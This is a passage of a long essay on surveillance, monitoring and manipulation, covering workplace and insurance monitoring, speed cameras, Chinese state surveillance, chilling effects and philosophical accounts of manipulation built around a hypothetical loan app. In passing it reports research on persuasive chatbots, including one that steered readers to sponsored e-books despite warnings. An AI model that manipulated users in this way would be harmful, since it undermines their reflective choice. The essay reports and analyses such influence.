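An average can hide large effects on a vulnerable minority. If a feed moved 2 percent of its users by one standard deviation and left everyone else alone, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations. By the earlier sample-size rule, detecting that takes about 40,000 people in each group. Measuring people's attitudes beforehand reduces the number needed, but such a minority would still be hard to detect in the feed experiments, and people in serious trouble may be less likely to join a study or finish it.

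Experiments that randomise individuals also miss effects that spread between people. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and people in the comparison group will read them too. Comparing the two groups then misses the effect they share. Stray and colleagues expect that applying their feeds to a whole platform would reduce polarisation more than their trial did, because less hostile users would share less hostile posts and creators would respond to the new incentives. The researchers also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

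None of this is evidence of harm. An unmeasured effect could be harmful, helpful or zero, and the longer trials give some reason to doubt that small effects accumulate. Six months of altered feeds narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 degrees, while one week on X had warmed feelings towards the other party by 2.1. The treatments and measures differed, but if every week had added as much as the first, the six-month figure should have been many times larger. The opinion changes produced by persuasive chatbots had mostly faded within ten months. Hostility between American parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for some four decades, so the rise began long before social media feeds existed.

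If critics dismiss every null result because the study was too short, no result could count against them. Researchers can study slow and shared effects in other ways. A platform could keep a random group of users on an older feed for years, or introduce a new one in some regions before others. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used a similar staggered rollout, Facebook's arrival at American colleges at different dates from 2004, and found that students' mental health worsened after it reached their campus. Because whole colleges joined at once, the comparison includes the effect of students' friends joining too. Nearly all of the study period predates the News Feed, so the study measures the effect of a social network's arrival and provides little evidence about ranking algorithms.

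## Does constant monitoring make people comply?

People can ignore a nudge, scroll past a post or close a chatbot with almost no consequences. An employer, an insurer or a state can add consequences by monitoring people and rewarding or punishing what they do. This often changes a single act that a machine can recognise, such as speeding. There is much less evidence that it improves something as broad as job performance, and many people go back to their old ways when the monitoring stops.

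### How watching works

The oldest explanation is deterrence, in which people weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty and the chance of being caught. A driver who faces a £100 fine and a one in a thousand chance of meeting a patrol stands to lose an average of 10 pence each time he speeds. If a camera photographs every speeding car, he stands to lose the whole £100. In *Speed cameras*, the College of Policing distinguishes general deterrence, when the threat of a penalty discourages people who have never paid one, from specific deterrence, when people who have paid one obey the rules to avoid another.

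Monitoring can also change behaviour without a penalty. One way is through self-censorship, when people avoid words, searches or associates that might count against them, including things that no rule forbids. A company can also show people the records it keeps on them, and a driver may brake more gently after learning that he brakes harder than most. An incentive adds money or another prize to that feedback.

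Monitoring can also reduce compliance by provoking the urge to restore a threatened freedom, sometimes by doing the forbidden thing. The psychologist Jack Brehm named this urge reactance in 1966. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found something like it in a 2006 laboratory game in which one player decided how many points to give a partner, who could first impose a minimum. Players who faced a low minimum gave less on average than players whose partners trusted them and set none. Partners did better by imposing a high minimum, because it limited how little resentful players could give. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the game in 2012 and found the same resentment, but it was seldom strong enough to leave partners worse off for imposing a minimum.

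### At work

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples of workers and experimental volunteers:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or abusing colleagues | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

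These correlations are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that the average monitored worker was more stressed than about 59 percent of the unmonitored workers. But employers usually justify monitoring by its effect on performance, which was nil. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) also found more stress and no gain in performance.

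The figure for counterproductive behaviour could arise because employers with more loafing buy more monitoring, rather than because monitoring causes loafing. All but one of the studies behind the figure took place outside the laboratory. Chase Thiel and colleagues tested the effect of monitoring in an experiment in which 200 American employees did a series of tasks and had a chance to cheat. Those told that software was monitoring them were more likely to cheat. The researchers attributed this to people feeling less responsible for their conduct under surveillance.

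Siegel and colleagues also found that it matters how an employer uses the records. Where the system gave workers feedback, monitoring had a correlation of −0.31 with job satisfaction and 0.27 with stress. Without feedback, neither correlation differed clearly from zero. Performance targets were also associated with lower satisfaction. Workers therefore seem to dislike the features that ought to make monitoring useful, although feedback was associated with slightly better performance (0.05, which could be chance).

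Although the average correlation between monitoring and performance is zero, the researchers estimate that 95 percent of the true correlations lie between about −0.2 and 0.2, so monitoring probably helps in some workplaces and harms performance in others. In the call centres studied in *The Invisible Eye*, agents handled calls better when they were assessed electronically more often. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that had installed software to spot signs of theft by waiters. They reported in 2015 that theft fell and revenue rose by about 7 percent, mainly because existing waiters changed their behaviour. In both cases the software recorded something close to what the employer wanted. Some of the evidence may not apply well to modern workplaces, since half the studies that Siegel and colleagues collected date from 2009 or earlier, and in one of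 them students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes.

Newer experiments suggest that people resent monitoring by an algorithm more than monitoring by a human supervisor. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) asked volunteers to think of ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI appeared to monitor them. More than 30 percent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7 percent of the other group, and the AI group produced fewer ideas. The resentment shrank when the researchers presented the AI as a way to help people improve. The volunteers were doing short tasks for strangers, and people who depend on their wages may react differently.

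Ride-hailing companies can't order their drivers to work, so their apps prompt them. Noam Scheiber reported in the New York Times in 2017 that when drivers tried to log off, Uber told them how close they were to an earnings figure, such as $10 short of $330. He also described a test in which its rival Lyft told some new drivers how much more they would earn by moving from a quiet shift to a busy one, and told others how much they were losing by not moving. The message about losses moved more hours to the busy shifts, but Lyft chose not to adopt it. Lindsey Cameron, who studied ride-hailing drivers for seven years, found that some followed the prompts and others tried to outwit them. Both groups felt they were making skilful choices and kept driving.

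In food delivery, riders' efforts to meet deadlines can make the deadlines shorter. The Chinese magazine Renwu reported in 2020 that the longest time a platform allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders ran red lights to avoid penalties for lateness, and the software then used their faster times to set shorter deadlines. After an outcry, the two largest platforms gave riders a few minutes' leeway.

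### When the insurer rides along

One in four American drivers has joined a scheme in which the insurer tracks their driving and sets the price accordingly, according to Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026). Jin and Vasserman (2019), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, used records of more than a million drivers to study an early scheme of this kind. New customers could plug a device into the car for up to six months to record behaviour such as harsh braking and driving at night. Safer drivers got a discount that continued after the monitoring ended.

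Drivers made 23 percent fewer claims in the tracked period than afterwards, once the researchers adjusted for trends among untracked drivers. The device was in use for an average of 142 days out of about 182, so tracking for the whole period would have cut claims by about 30 percent. Claims didn't change similarly between later periods, when no drivers were tracked, so a large part of the improvement ended with the tracking.

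This study can't show whether any of the improvement lasted. The drivers were new customers, so Jin and Vasserman had no earlier claims data and could only compare the tracked period with the period after it. That comparison would miss any improvement that continued once the device was removed. After tracking, drivers who had completed it were still 22 percent safer than those who had never had the device. The researchers attribute this mostly to careful drivers being more willing to volunteer, which is plausible, but better habits could account for some of it.

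The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 1,449 drivers. An app recorded how all of them drove, and three groups also received weekly feedback and could earn up to $100 over 12 weeks. Compared with drivers who were only recorded, these groups cut speeding by 11 to 13 percent, hard braking by 16 to 21 percent and rapid acceleration by 16 to 25 percent. Results were similar whether the feedback covered everything, a goal chosen by an algorithm or a goal chosen by the driver.

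The groups were still driving more safely six weeks after the feedback and payments ended. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers had formed habits, and as some reassurance for insurers who fear that people drive well only when they are watched. But the app kept recording throughout those six weeks. The trial is good evidence that the gains can outlast the payments, but it did not test whether they last once the recording stops.

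Drivers in the trial didn't use their phones any less. Jeffrey Ebert, who led it, blames the scoring, because the app gave the equivalent of an A to the average participant, who handled a phone during 6 percent of driving time. Two other trials targeted only phone use and had better results. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* found that neither weekly comparisons with other drivers nor the promise of a payment at the end had an effect alone, but together they cut phone use by 15 percent. Paying the same amount in weekly installments that drivers could lose cut it by 21 percent, though the difference between the two schemes could be due to chance. Doubling the money did not reduce phone use further.

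Ebert, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving*, gave one group of drivers a phone mount, tips, points, weekly goals and a competition, and their phone use fell by 20.5 percent. A second group also received cash, and their phone use fell by 27.6 percent. Both reductions lasted another 25 to 65 days, until the insurer finished rating the drivers and the measurements ended.

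Ebert estimates that there would be 300,000 fewer crashes a year if every American driver joined a scheme like the one in the 2025 trial. That assumes the three quarters of drivers who do not volunteer would respond like those who do. Jin and Vasserman calculated that the average driver would give up $93 to avoid tracking, and that safer drivers mind it less. The drivers whose behaviour insurers most want to change are therefore the hardest to recruit, unless tracking becomes compulsory.

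### Cameras on roads and streets

Speed cameras are among the best-supported examples of monitoring that makes people comply. The College of Policing's summary covers 51 studies from more than a dozen countries. At sites with cameras, the share of vehicles over the limit was 52 percent lower than at sites without them, collisions were 19 percent lower, and severe or fatal collisions were 21 percent lower. Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed*, reviewed 94 studies and pooled the 13 that reported enough detail. Average speed was 7.6 km/h lower with cameras. They cite a rule of thumb that each extra km/h raises the risk of an injury crash by about 3 percent. On that basis, the lower speed should prevent about a fifth of such crashes, which is close to the College's figure of 18 percent.

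The true effect is probably a little smaller. Authorities tend to install cameras after a bad run of crashes, and some of those runs would have ended anyway. Amancio and colleagues also left out unpublished studies, and the review behind the College's summary didn't check for publication bias.

Drivers learn where the cameras are, and many brake just before one and accelerate just after it, which researchers call the kangaroo jump. Some then drive faster than before, apparently to make up the lost time. *The effectiveness of fixed speed cameras on Iranian taxi drivers* found that drivers do the kangaroo jump less where several cameras stand close together, perhaps because repeated braking is tedious.

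Average-speed checks catch drivers who slow down only for the cameras. Two cameras ten kilometres apart record when each car passes, and at a limit of 100 km/h nobody can legally cover the distance in under six minutes. A driver who slows for both cameras but does 130 in between takes less than five minutes and gets a fine. The cameras are much like ordinary speed cameras, but they measure speed over the whole stretch, which is closer to what the authorities care about. SWOV's *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?* reports a 30 percent fall in crashes with these checks and a 56 percent fall in serious and fatal crashes.

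Enforcement can also reduce one kind of crash while increasing another. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* summarises a review of traffic-light cameras in which Erke found about 10 percent fewer right-angle collisions but 40 percent more rear-end collisions, presumably because drivers braked sharply to avoid a ticket. Another review in the same summary found fewer crashes with casualties overall.

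Ordinary street cameras reduce crime less. Eric Piza and colleagues pooled 76 evaluations in 2019, and *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) puts the average fall in crime at about 10 percent. The biggest drop was in car parks. Violent crime fell by about 4 percent, which could be chance. A thief may consider the risk of being caught before breaking into a car, but someone in a fight outside a pub probably doesn't.

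Cameras reduced crime when someone watched them live, but had no detectable effect when they only recorded. Cameras alone also did much less than cameras combined with several other measures, such as better lighting and guards. In some English schemes, the operators had no direct line to the police, so they had to ring the emergency number, and their calls got no priority. Software has made it far cheaper to watch every screen, but that only helps if someone goes to the scene.

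### What states can stop

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang links people's identity cards to their physical characteristics and continuously checks for behaviour that the authorities associate with unrest, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026). The police sometimes act on its probabilistic results. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the platform's police app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. According to an internal bulletin that journalists published the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training and detained another 706 as criminals.

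The software chose whom to investigate, but the power over people's lives came from the camps, and no nudge comes near that power. The accuracy of the predictions hardly mattered to a state that was willing to lock up the wrong people. Fear of such a system may keep people obedient even if it picks them almost at random, though obeying would then give them little protection.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local governments elsewhere in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, their data covered 9,267 incidents and nearly 3 million government contracts. Comparing places with and without the technology would mislead, because places with more unrest buy more of it. The researchers used the weather instead,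 because people protest less in the rain. Weather that suited a protest led to fewer protests in areas that had already bought more facial recognition than in areas that had bought less.

This is a clever way round the problem, but it measures only events that reached the news. Facial recognition may have made people afraid to gather, or it may have helped the police find organisers early. A government that invests in cameras may have hired more police at the same time.

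China's social credit system has a fiercer reputation than either of these but deserves it less. The state doesn't give every citizen a single score based on watching all they do, though foreign accounts often say it does. Under a 2014 government plan, ministries, courts and cities have built a patchwork of records and blacklists, much of it about whether companies obey regulations. The part that affects individuals most is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have failed to carry out a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt. People on the list can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. Officials said that by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. They also credited the lists with making about 3.5 million people and companies meet their obligations, but without a comparison group nobody knows how many would have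 done so anyway.

Some Chinese cities score their residents. In Rongcheng, everyone began with 1,000 points and could gain some by volunteering or lose some by breaking traffic rules. Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users and reported in 2019 that about 80 percent approved of social credit, but only 7 percent knew that they were part of a local government scheme. A score can't deter people who don't know that they have one. People may also approve of the system because they don't know how the state could use it. Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao found in 2022 that support fell when they told people that the state could use it for repression.

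### Silence is not agreement

People who don't protest may have changed their minds, or they may be afraid. The economist Timur Kuran calls the second case preference falsification, in which people say in public what they don't believe in private. He used it to explain why almost nobody foresaw the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe, since each person who hated the regime could see only other people's obedience.

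Researchers use list experiments to measure the gap between what people say when asked directly and what they believe. Half the respondents see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of trust in the government. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement, but no individual has revealed whether they do. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China in 2019 and estimated support for the regime at about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Support was still considerable, and the estimate depends on respondents reporting their counts honestly.

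Punishing speech can even spread the ideas behind it. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020) examined more than 300 million tweets from Saudi Arabia, where the state had jailed well-known critics. Those critics mostly stopped dissenting after their imprisonment, but their followers criticised the ruling family more than before, and other prominent dissenters carried on.

Milder surveillance may also quieten people who have done nothing wrong, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A natural test came in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the American government was collecting. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, fell by nearly 30 percent. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. People searched less for terms they thought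 might get them into trouble with the American government, and outside the United States they also searched less for personally sensitive ones.

Neither study has a control group, because the news reached everyone at once. The researchers had to estimate what would have happened without it from earlier trends and from topics that should not have been affected. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with events, and two men had bombed the Boston Marathon that April, so some of the later decline may reflect fading interest. Views of Penney's comparison articles didn't fall in the same way, which supports his conclusion, though those articles weren't about terrorism. Google's public figures show relative popularity, not the number of searches. Sören Preibusch tracked how people protected their privacy online after the revelations and found little change.

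Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 people a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes and reminded a randomly chosen group of them that the government might be monitoring what they did online. Among those reminded, people who thought most others disagreed with them were less willing to speak up. The effect was strongest in people who considered such surveillance justified. The study is small and measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

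Taken together, I find the case for some chilling effect fairly strong and the case for any particular size of it weak.

### Why control wears off, and where it has lasted

People who are monitored soon learn what is being measured. One example is the "kangaroo jump", in which drivers brake for a speed camera and accelerate once they have passed it. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees for faking keyboard activity, which its software counted as work. A local television station reported in 2019 that ride-hailing drivers at an airport near Washington switched off their apps together, waited for the software to detect a shortage of cars and raise the fare, and then switched them back on. When people game a measure, their records show compliance even though their behaviour hasn't improved.

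Rewards can also weaken a motive that was already there. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments. In most of them, people did something interesting, such as a puzzle, with or without a reward, and researchers then measured how long they carried on in their free time. People rewarded for doing the task, finishing it or doing it well carried on for less time, by 0.40, 0.36 and 0.28 standard deviations respectively. Praise increased the time by 0.33 standard deviations.

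Robert Eisenberger, David Pierce and Judy Cameron disputed this in the same journal issue. In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko pooled 145 experiments and found that rewards increased people's interest in dull tasks. On interesting tasks, rewards reduced interest when they were tangible, expected and had little to do with how well people did. The two sides partly agree, since Deci and colleagues had also found that rewards reduced interest mainly in tasks people liked. This may be why the insured drivers kept up their improvement after the payments ended, since few people enjoy braking gently for its own sake and the payments had little interest to reduce.

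A penalty can also reduce compliance. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) had six of ten Israeli day-care centres introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but began to treat the fine as the price of being late. A much larger fine would probably have worked, as Falk and Kosfeld's high minimum did.

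The clearest case of old habits returning comes from hospitals. Bradley Staats, Hengchen Dai and colleagues (2017) studied electronic badges that recorded whether staff in 71 hospital units cleaned their hands. Compliance rose a great deal at first, then slipped, and fell below its starting level when the hospitals stopped monitoring. The researchers suspected that the badges had replaced the staff's own reasons for washing their hands, and that those reasons did not return when the monitoring ended. Siegel and colleagues left handwashing studies out of their meta-analysis because handwashing, unlike most work, is one well-defined act.

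People have kept complying where monitoring has continued. Drivers don't seem to grow indifferent to speed cameras, and the College of Policing notes that the estimated benefits exceeded the costs by at least three to one, and by more over five years or longer. Fear of cameras can also affect driving slightly beyond the places that have them. One study recorded 21 percent fewer crashes on a motorway without cameras. Because monitoring is now so cheap, an operator with lasting control over people may never need to find out how they would behave unmonitored.

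The change in behaviour has also partly lasted where people wanted it themselves. Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2009) offered half of 878 smokers at a large American company up to $750 to quit, and used a chemical test to check whether they had. Nine or twelve months after joining the study, 14.7 percent of those offered money had quit, compared with 5.0 percent of the rest. Six months later, with no more money to earn, the figures were 9.4 and 3.6 percent. More than a third of the quitters who had been offered money were smoking again, but the offer had still more than doubled the number who stayed off cigarettes.

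## When does influence become manipulation, and what does being watched cost?

The smokers in the quitting trial knew who was offering them money, what they had to do for it and how the company would check. App users often know much less about how the app influences them. Philosophers disagree about when such influence becomes manipulation, and an invented case helps to compare their answers.

Suppose a budgeting app can read Ruth's bank balance. Her rent is due on Friday, she has $40 left, and she has opened the app at two in the morning four nights in a row. The software infers that she is distressed and offers her $300 within two minutes. The loan costs $45 for every two weeks she keeps it. The app displays this price accurately but doesn't explain why it made the offer at that moment.

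### Three accounts and one loan

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Ruth can see the offer but not the inference behind it, so on this account the company is manipulating her. The paper gives a similar example of banks advertising high-interest loans to desperate people. It finds nothing manipulative in a doctor's contact details appearing on a health website, but would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisement that reached people who seemed depressed at the hours when those people probably felt worst.

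Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence has trouble with open pressure. If Ruth refuses and the app asks again every night for two weeks, the pressure is not hidden, but most people would call a friend who did this manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as everyday forms of manipulation that are hard for the target to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that such tactics are usually failed attempts at concealment, since people who recognise an influence can allow for it. That seems unlikely for nagging, which wears people down even when they recognise it.

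Robert Noggle, who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry, proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. If the offer makes Ruth think only about quick cash and overlook the $45, her attention is faulty. But her fear about the rent is reasonable, and the app didn't cause it. A lender who waits for a justified fear and then makes an accurate offer may not have caused any faulty state of mind.

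Noggle, in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, extends the idea to nagging. He argues that manipulative pressure works only when people act against their own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. Manipulation is then an attempt to get someone to make a mistake, either in what they think or feel, or by giving in to pressure. If Ruth believes the loan is unwise but takes it on the tenth night to stop the messages, she has made this kind of mistake. If she has worked out that her landlord's late fee is more than $45, she may not have made a mistake.

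Somebody then has to decide what counts as a mistake. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called various sales practices manipulative. Sarah Skwire objects, according to the Encyclopedia, because she suspects they did so only because they thought customers' choices too irrational to explain any other way. Used this way, the charge of manipulation can become an excuse for overruling people, especially those with little power.

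Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, gives a broader account in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), describing manipulation as influence that fails to respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Waiting until two in the morning to offer Ruth a loan she could have considered at noon seems to fail this test, even if she knows about the timing and the loan suits her. Nagging probably fails it too. His wording also avoids a problem with the older idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, that idea excludes almost every case, including Ruth's, because she still thinks about the loan. A looser reading would count dressing well for a job interview as manipulation.

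Sunstein's account leaves some cases unclear, though. In *Manipulation*, he asks readers to judge several, including a credit card promoted with a low introductory rate and pictures of happy customers, and cigarette packets with frightening pictures. The cigarette pictures work through fear, but the danger is real, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the fear helps smokers to reflect.

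Small changes to the loan offer show where the accounts differ:

| What the app does | Hidden influence | Inducing a mistake | Disrespect for reflective choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times an accurate offer to Ruth's distress without telling her | Manipulation | Only if the aim is a loan she would think unwise | Manipulation |
| Makes the same offer and explains the timing | Not manipulation, if she understands | Only if the aim is a loan she would think unwise | Probably manipulation |
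| Openly repeats the offer until she gives in | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Makes the offer at noon and shows the likely total cost | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

A company that thinks only hidden influence is wrong could keep timing its offers to reach people when they are distressed, as long as it told them it was doing so, but it would probably have to stop if it accepted Sunstein's account.

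All three accounts are easiest to apply when somebody meant to reach Ruth at her worst. More probably, the software tried offers at many hours, and loans sold well at two in the morning. The Encyclopedia describes several ways to handle such cases. One can drop the requirement of intent, keep it and conclude that no manipulation took place, or say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk suggests that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method shows those people any reasons to act. On his view, a company can be guilty of manipulation if it lets software search for whatever sells and never checks the results.

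### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Suppose Ruth takes the loan, pays her rent and repays the lender two weeks later. She is $45 poorer but still has her flat. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from undermining a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person changes course and ends up worse off. If the offer was manipulative, Ruth suffered process harm and perhaps no outcome harm. If she had accepted a fair offer at noon and lost her job a week later, she might have had a bad outcome without process harm. Researchers have to measure the two separately, since using more manipulative tactics did not consistently make the chatbot better at influencing people.

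Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it leads them towards their own goals. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and wakes up one day to find it gone. He would be glad, but also confused and suspicious, because he could no longer explain his own behaviour. They also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own flat even though a decorator might do it better. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh the harm.

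Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The first is Kantian and concerns people's dignity and control over their own lives. The second concerns welfare, because a manipulator displaces the choice of the person who has to live with the result and who often knows best what suits them. A borrower, for example, knows whether her sister would lend her the rent, and the lender probably doesn't.

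Other philosophers doubt that manipulation always reduces autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own decisions. Sarah Buss points out that manipulators typically rely on their victims to choose, so they don't take the choice away. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so only empirical tests can show whether autonomy has suffered. This is a strong point about a single loan offer. But Susser and colleagues worry most about manipulation becoming routine in daily life, and testing one offer would reveal little about that.

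### The defence of nudging and its critics

Defenders of nudging start from the premise that nobody can present a choice neutrally, which was Carolyn's problem in the school cafeterias. A surgeon has to mention first either the 90 percent of patients who survive or the 10 percent who die. Danaher (2017), in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, agrees that a pension scheme employees must opt into reflects somebody's values just as much as one they must opt out of.

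Nudged employees can also still leave the scheme, and the nudge may help them to do what they want. Economists often describe impatience with a hyperbolic curve:

present value = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × days of delay)

Suppose *k* is 0.2. An employee offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow values the later sum at 110 ÷ 1.2, or about $92, so she takes the $100. If the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, she values them at about $14.30 and $15.30, so she prefers to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, she will change her mind and take the $100. Automatic enrolment in a pension supports the preference she has when she looks ahead, and she can still opt out if she would rather have the money now. Many people seem to approve of such arrangements. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which solid majorities of Europeans and Americans supported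 nudges.

Some influence is inevitable, but that doesn't justify every influence. In the Encyclopedia's example, Jones is going to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, and he uses this to push a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Jones isn't excused just because somebody would have bumped the rival anyway. Similarly, the budgeting app has to put something on its home screen, but its designers don't have to put a loan there when Ruth is most anxious. Defending a nudge therefore means defending the designer's aims, and critics argue that those aims may conflict with the user's. For example, Ruth's lender earns more the longer she takes to repay.

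People's approval is also weaker evidence if the nudge helped to produce it. After months of offers, Ruth may come to see borrowing as a normal way to pay the rent and sincerely say in a survey that she values the service. The same problem arose with the feed that taught its reader to like sensational posts. A better test would explain the timing of the offers to everyone, then compare Ruth's views with those of similar people who never received them. Krpan and Urbaník (2021), in *From libertarian paternalism to liberalism*, report a related criticism, that officials who steer everyone towards what they consider good for people ignore differences in what people value.

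Danaher reports that critics find the claim that options stay open somewhat disingenuous even for pensions, because the planners hope that employees won't make any choice. The claim is weaker still for an adaptive system, because the burden of avoidance that Mills described grows with every new offer. If Ruth has a 3 percent chance of accepting each offer, her chance of accepting at least one of ten is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent. For sixty offers it is about 84 percent. Repeated messages usually lose some of their effect, which would lower these figures, but a system that timed its offers for when she was most likely to accept could raise them. She can still refuse every offer, but that protects her much less than being able to stop the offers with a single refusal.

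### Does disclosure cure the problem?

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right, explaining a nudge would weaken its effect. Bruns and colleagues tested this by pooling 117 comparisons between transparent and covert nudges, from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. The transparent nudges changed behaviour slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.23.

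The small advantage of transparent nudges over covert ones may not be real. Two corrections for small studies' tendency to report larger effects reduced it to −0.09 and −0.04, neither clearly different from zero, while another kind of correction raised it to 0.40. In the studies that also had a group with no nudge, transparent and covert nudges worked about equally well. The safest conclusion is that transparency did not make these nudges weaker.

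The evidence covers a narrow range of nudges. About 88 percent of the comparisons involved defaults, and only two came from field studies, with an average difference of 0.02. Almost all the studies used hypothetical choices or small stakes, and in several the disclosure included a request to help the researchers, which probably encouraged participants to go along with the nudge. The findings may not apply to something as different from an announced default in an online survey as a loan offer timed to someone's mood.

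The result means designers can no longer excuse hiding a default by assuming that disclosure would ruin it. We learn much less from it about autonomy. People who behave the same way after a disclosure may have understood the nudge and been happy to follow it, ignored the notice, or understood the nudge and still been unable to resist. The average effect would be the same in each case. In the e-book experiment, most people still chose a sponsored book from the persuasive chatbot even with labels and a warning, and we can't tell which of these explanations applies to them. Researchers could learn more by first asking people what they want, then checking whether a disclosure helps those who don't want the promoted option to avoid it.

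Whether a notice makes influence acceptable also depends partly on what it explains. Susser and colleagues argue that people need to know who is trying to influence them, how and why. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance explaining that the healthier food is displayed more prominently so that customers are more likely to choose it. She thinks this may be enough to make the nudge acceptable, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere. But if Facebook favoured one candidate's views in people's feeds, a notice that its algorithm promotes the company's commercial success would not be enough. She adds that people do not consent to being deceived when they agree to share their data.

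A lender could truthfully tell Ruth, "We use your data to show you relevant offers," or "We offer loans when your behaviour suggests that you are anxious about money." Only the second statement would help her decide whether to trust the offer. If the company would be embarrassed to print that statement, it has reason to doubt whether it should time offers this way.

### What being watched costs

Even if the app never offers Ruth a loan, its owner has learned something she told nobody. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) warns that such systems often reveal facts that people want to hide or don't know about themselves. The best reply is that people have always drawn conclusions about one another, and that the harm comes from how they use those conclusions. A bank that notices signs of distress could offer to delay a payment. Inferences about individuals are also often wrong,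 but errors can hurt Ruth too. A lender might mark her as a bad risk because she works night shifts, and she can't correct a record she doesn't know exists.

Companies usually defend tracking and nudging by saying that users consented. Yeung cites an estimate that reading all the privacy policies a person encounters in a year would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. Reading them wouldn't solve the problem, because the harm often builds up across hundreds of companies, so no single agreement looks dangerous. Companies also find uses for data that they didn't foresee when they collected it. Defaults and page design easily sway people's privacy preferences, so a company can use them to get consent for further nudging. And a notice detailed enough to be accurate is too long to read, while a short one leaves out details that matter. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the transparency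 paradox.

We take patients' consent to operations seriously even though they don't understand surgery. But a surgeon has a duty to act in the patient's interest, and asks about one operation shortly before performing it. A lender normally has no such duty, though it could ask a similarly specific question that Ruth can sensibly answer, such as "May we use the times you log in to decide when to offer you loans?" Yeung's objections are therefore much stronger against blanket consent than against consent to a particular use.

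Consent also doesn't protect people who were never asked for it, such as the friends of those who took Cambridge Analytica's quiz. Technical measures can offer them partial protection. Müller mentions differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to query results so that they are nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is in the database.

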